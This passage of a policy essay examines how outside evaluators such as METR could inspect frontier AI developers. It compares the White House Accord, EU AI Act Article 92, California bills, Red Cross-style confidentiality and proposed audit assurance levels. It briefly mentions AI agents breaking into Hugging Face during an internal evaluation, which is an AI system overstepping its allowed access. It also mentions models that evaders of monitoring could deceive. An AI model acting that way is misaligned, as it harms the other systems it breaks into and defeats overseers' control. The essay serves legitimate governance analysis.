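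Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that recruitment can spread safety practices between companies. When a new employee says that one of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise the practice to fit in, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits want. If Amodei is right, skilled staff can influence AI companies somewhat as foreign donors influence governments that want to look respectable.

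### Reasons the timing suggests

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was calling for restraint while ahead of its competitors, with two profitable quarters in a row. A slowdown could protect a leader's position, and a respected evaluator might reassure investors. Karpf allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but objects to the industry policing itself in either case.

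The share sale is weak evidence of why Anthropic let METR in, because a harsh report could also have frightened investors away. The company's decision to delay training is better evidence. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next top model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. That is a real sacrifice in a fast-moving industry, though outsiders can't know whether the model would have been ready in November.

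Companies may also hope that accepting evaluators will spare them stricter rules. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, AI companies pitch evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down. This does not fit well with Amodei's call to slow down, or with his 30 November proposal asking Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory. A cynic could answer that his company already meets the rule he proposed.

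California's lawsuit over OpenAI's safety record can't have started OpenAI's negotiations with evaluators. The state sued in the same week that OpenAI announced its four assessors, but the negotiations had been under way since at least early October. ITPro overstates the role of politics when it writes that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act. In the sentence ITPro quotes, OpenAI says only that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord.

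### What six companies signed

Trump signed the Accord, a short document, on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei and Musk. Each company promised four layers of control, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Engineers monitor what models can do and keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside "auditor or evaluator" checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports.

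None of this requires an evaluator to work inside the company, interview staff or publish anything. The Accord names no common auditor or testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*), though the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The agreement has no legal force, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment at most. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) uses the phrase "morally binding" for it.

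Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI do not appear to have announced any embedded evaluators. They may still be complying with the Accord, since a developer could probably satisfy the third layer by hiring a firm to check its monitoring for a week. Google and Meta also gave METR access to internal models in the spring. But Hassabis and Musk both backed embedding in September, and neither of their companies seems to have followed Anthropic.

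The Accord may have made it easier for OpenAI to offer less, because in November the company could cite it instead of Altman's stronger pledge. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step", according to *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) in The Western Journal, a partisan outlet that describes the White House as trying to avoid heavy regulation. That description fits companies that had promised nothing before, but not OpenAI.

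### When rivals inspect each other

Anthropic and OpenAI had already tried inspection without an intermediary. In the early summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results together that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The testers queried the models remotely, and each company relaxed some of its external safeguards for the tests.

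Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too readily helped a simulated user make drugs or biological weapons. It judged that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better on most tests, which is a good sign that the results were honest. OpenAI found that Claude declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more errors. Each company had designed its tests around its own models, so the two sets of results were hard to compare.

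A competitor is a skilled inspector with good reason to look hard for faults, but anything it inspects is revealed to a rival. In the earlier calculation, p is therefore 1, so a developer can safely show a competitor only things that would do little damage if they leaked. OpenAI and Anthropic roughly followed this pattern. The models they tested were already on sale, and neither company showed the other its training records, incident logs or unreleased models. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested.

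The rivalry continued during the exercise. Shortly before publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of service, although it said it would still allow safety testing. American and Soviet inspectors checked each other's missile sites for years without a neutral body, but they had a treaty right to be there, whereas a company that depends on its competitor's terms of service can lose access suddenly.

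### What the law requires so far

The European Union has gone furthest towards a right of entry. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that supply general-purpose models. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model to check whether the company complies, if the company's documents are not enough to tell, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including the source code.

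A company that refuses the evaluation faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If the developer sees a 5 per cent chance that the evaluation will leak a secret worth €10 billion, its expected loss is €500 million, so it should let the experts in. If the secret is worth €15 billion, the expected loss is €750 million and the company might prefer to pay the fine. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe if necessary to deal with a serious risk, which would cost the company more than the fine.

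Article 92 gives access to a model but does not mention private interviews with staff, which a Red Cross delegate would ask for. The Act also mainly concerns models that companies supply in Europe, so a developer could argue that a model it uses only for its own research in California is outside the Commission's reach. Internal use can still affect other companies, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation.

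California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't require them to give anyone access for inspection. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with the law and kept a separate policy, which suggests that a required document can easily become a formality. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but not if they talk to a private evaluator, who is best placed to understand what they are describing.

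Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic backed, provides for annual audits from 2028. Annual audits suit factories better than AI companies, which can train a model, use it internally and replace it between audits. The audits will also be weaker if developers can choose a lenient auditor, as factories in Gujarat could before the experiment there.

Two California bills dealt with the auditors themselves. In its early 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could choose whether to seek certification, which would have given them a defence if someone sued over an injury. A developer that refused would have given up only that defence. AB 1405, in its 2025 version, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and allowed the public to report their misconduct. This would have helped remove bad auditors, but it would not have given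 good ones access to developers.

Amodei opposes giving AI companies protection from lawsuits in exchange for accepting audits. In his November proposal, companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the new rules. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could, under certain conditions, stop a company from training or releasing a model. States could add stricter rules.

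He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a voluntary wait of 14 days. The difference is reasonable if waiting is less of a disadvantage when competitors have to wait too, and it gives some idea of how much less a company will do alone than it thinks all developers should do together.

Here is how these measures compare on access:

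| Measure | Who chooses the inspector | What the developer must open or report | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Developer | Enough for an outsider to assess its controls; no level of access specified | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | European Commission | The model, including source code if requested | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
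| California SB 53 | Nobody inspects | Safety framework and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813, early 2025 version | Developer, from licensed bodies | Whatever certification requires | Loss of a defence in lawsuits |
| Amodei's proposal | Government tests or licenses testers; choice of embedded evaluators unclear | Models for testing, plus employee-like access | Not spelled out |

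Critics attack the proposal from both sides. Trump has warned that strict regulation could slow American companies and let China catch up, according to InfoCom. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks slowing down isn't enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's plan but doubts that the tests would constrain companies. He can't see how to specify a risk report that a company such as xAI or Meta couldn't easily game.

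### Does the Red Cross model carry over?

Each step in the argument for copying the ICRC is partly wrong. The first is that AI developers are rivals who hide things from each other, as belligerents do. The second is that the ICRC persuades belligerents to open their prisons by staying neutral and keeping its findings private. The third is that developers should therefore let an evaluator inspect them if it does the same.

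Rival AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't hold each other's people captive, so neither can reassure the other about captives or threaten to mistreat them. They therefore lack one motive for reciprocity that warring parties have. This difference matters less because reciprocity explained surprisingly little about who admitted the ICRC. Like Ukraine, developers also need outsiders' approval, in their case from recruits, customers, investors and legislators.

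A more serious difference is that the inspections serve different people. An ICRC delegate tries to help prisoners, and their captor can fix many of their problems after a private talk. The people a dangerous AI model might harm are mostly outside the company. They need to know whether to trust it, and so do the officials who might regulate it. Developers who want to slow down together look more like states negotiating arms control, since each wants proof of what the others are doing.

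The second step, that neutrality and confidentiality secure access, seems wrong about neutrality. Anthropic is working with Faculty, whose owner has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, and OpenAI has given access to Goodfire, whose main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. Developers choose their evaluators and can pick a friendly one. Neutrality instead makes an evaluator's findings more believable. METR's approval is more valuable to Anthropic than Faculty's because METR takes no fees from developers.

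A developer may want confidentiality for its trade secrets but not for an evaluator's findings. Both companies insisted on protecting trade secrets, but Anthropic gave its deepest access to an evaluator whose findings it cannot veto, because it wanted someone to tell the public things it could not prove by itself. An evaluator who promised ICRC-style silence would have been little use for this. A developer with more to hide might well prefer silence, and might grant access to an evaluator who promised it. Only the company and the evaluator would then know about the danger.

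Evaluators would also struggle to match the ICRC's promise to commanders that its delegates won't testify, which international courts have upheld. Private evaluators have no comparable protection, and the US Supreme Court has denied it to financial auditors, their closest counterparts. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the Court refused to let an accounting firm keep its working papers from the tax authorities, reasoning that an independent auditor's duty is to the public. If a court took the same view of AI evaluators, California could ask for their notes in its case against OpenAI. Developers' lawyers presumably know this when they decide what an evaluator may see.

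Evaluators can be neutral between companies more easily than about the dangers of AI. An evaluator whose staff think advanced AI could kill millions of people may treat Google and OpenAI alike and still look partisan to an executive who considers the danger exaggerated. The ICRC avoids a similar problem by not saying who is right in a war. An evaluator of catastrophic risk can't avoid judging how dangerous AI is, because the developer has asked it to do that.

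### Telling different people different things

Writing two reports is one answer to the objection that the public is the audience. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the full version to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Especially sensitive material could go to a few auditors working on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who would be among the auditors, though the paper says authorship doesn't imply that their organisations endorse it.

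A board can act on a trade secret without publishing it, and under the White House Accord, evaluators' reports already go to a committee of directors. But directors have a duty to the company and may own its shares. A regulator is more independent and can force changes, so a developer will be more afraid of what a regulator reads, especially if the developer faces a lawsuit over its safety record.

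The public would still have to take the summary on trust. To help people judge how far to trust it, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much an auditor had to rely on the company's word. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out deception serious enough to affect their conclusions, but nobody can yet do an audit at level 3 or 4.

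A label like this would help readers tell METR's work at Anthropic from a review of selected tests at OpenAI, even if both companies call their arrangements embedding. The label would also need an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues warn that some findings can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. They want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

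### Inspecting everyone at once

Anthropic's rivals can read METR's reports on Anthropic while revealing nothing about themselves. Inspecting every developer at the same time would reduce this disadvantage. Suppose each developer gains public trust worth 2 from an inspection and loses 3 because competitors learn from the published report. A developer inspected alone would lose 1 overall, so it would refuse. If all its competitors are inspected too, it also gains information worth 2 from their reports, for an overall gain of 1.

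A developer could do even better by waiting for the others to open up and then refusing, since it would gain the 2 from their reports and lose nothing. The arrangement therefore holds only if the penalty for refusing is greater than 1, perhaps because customers assume the worst about the one company that stays out. METR's four-company report in the spring had no such penalty, because a company could withdraw before the end without outsiders finding out.

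In one version of *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails. This would give each company a strong interest in the others' safety, but the most careful developer is unlikely to accept a rule that lets the most careless one halt its work. Amodei notes that some ways of coordinating the pace of development are legally difficult and would need government support. An intermediary that collects information from each company without passing it on should raise fewer legal problems than executives comparing plans directly, but the companies would still need legal advice before agreeing to slow down together.

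### Who should inspect if the law requires it

A statute could penalize any developer that refuses inspection and stop developers from choosing their own inspector. It could also designate an AI evaluator, which no treaty does in the way the Geneva Conventions name the ICRC. Someone would still have to decide whether the inspector should be a public agency or a private body.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine existing audit regimes, which cover aircraft safety, radio devices, medical software, large online platforms, company accounts, securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. For each regime, it scores conditions such as the harm an accident could do to bystanders, the cost of checking a company's claims, the sensitivity of the information and the number of competing firms. It then records who wrote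 the rules, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

Public bodies tended to do more of the inspection work where the dangers were greater, the information was more sensitive and a few firms dominated the market. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public bodies and the plants' own staff collect the evidence, but only public bodies judge it.

Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, particularly those that require looking inside the model. Private firms could test models from the outside and audit companies' security and management, under public oversight. Current arrangements are almost the reverse, since METR, a private nonprofit, has the deepest known access to a developer, and federal reviews of models are voluntary.

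Brundage and colleagues trust private auditors more, partly because they doubt governments can supply all the expertise and flexibility required. They want a public-interest body, like the board that oversees American accounting firms, to audit the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. They also want set terms of engagement, so that developers can't shop for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

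The nine regimes can't settle the disagreement, because Stein and colleagues recorded who does the auditing but didn't measure how well it works. Regulators may have taken over auditing in dangerous industries for political reasons, without making those industries safer. Some of the scores are also crude. They measured public concern about an industry's risks, for instance, by counting Google News results. But the study does show that staffing could be a practical obstacle to public inspection. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI, many times the size of METR's technical team.
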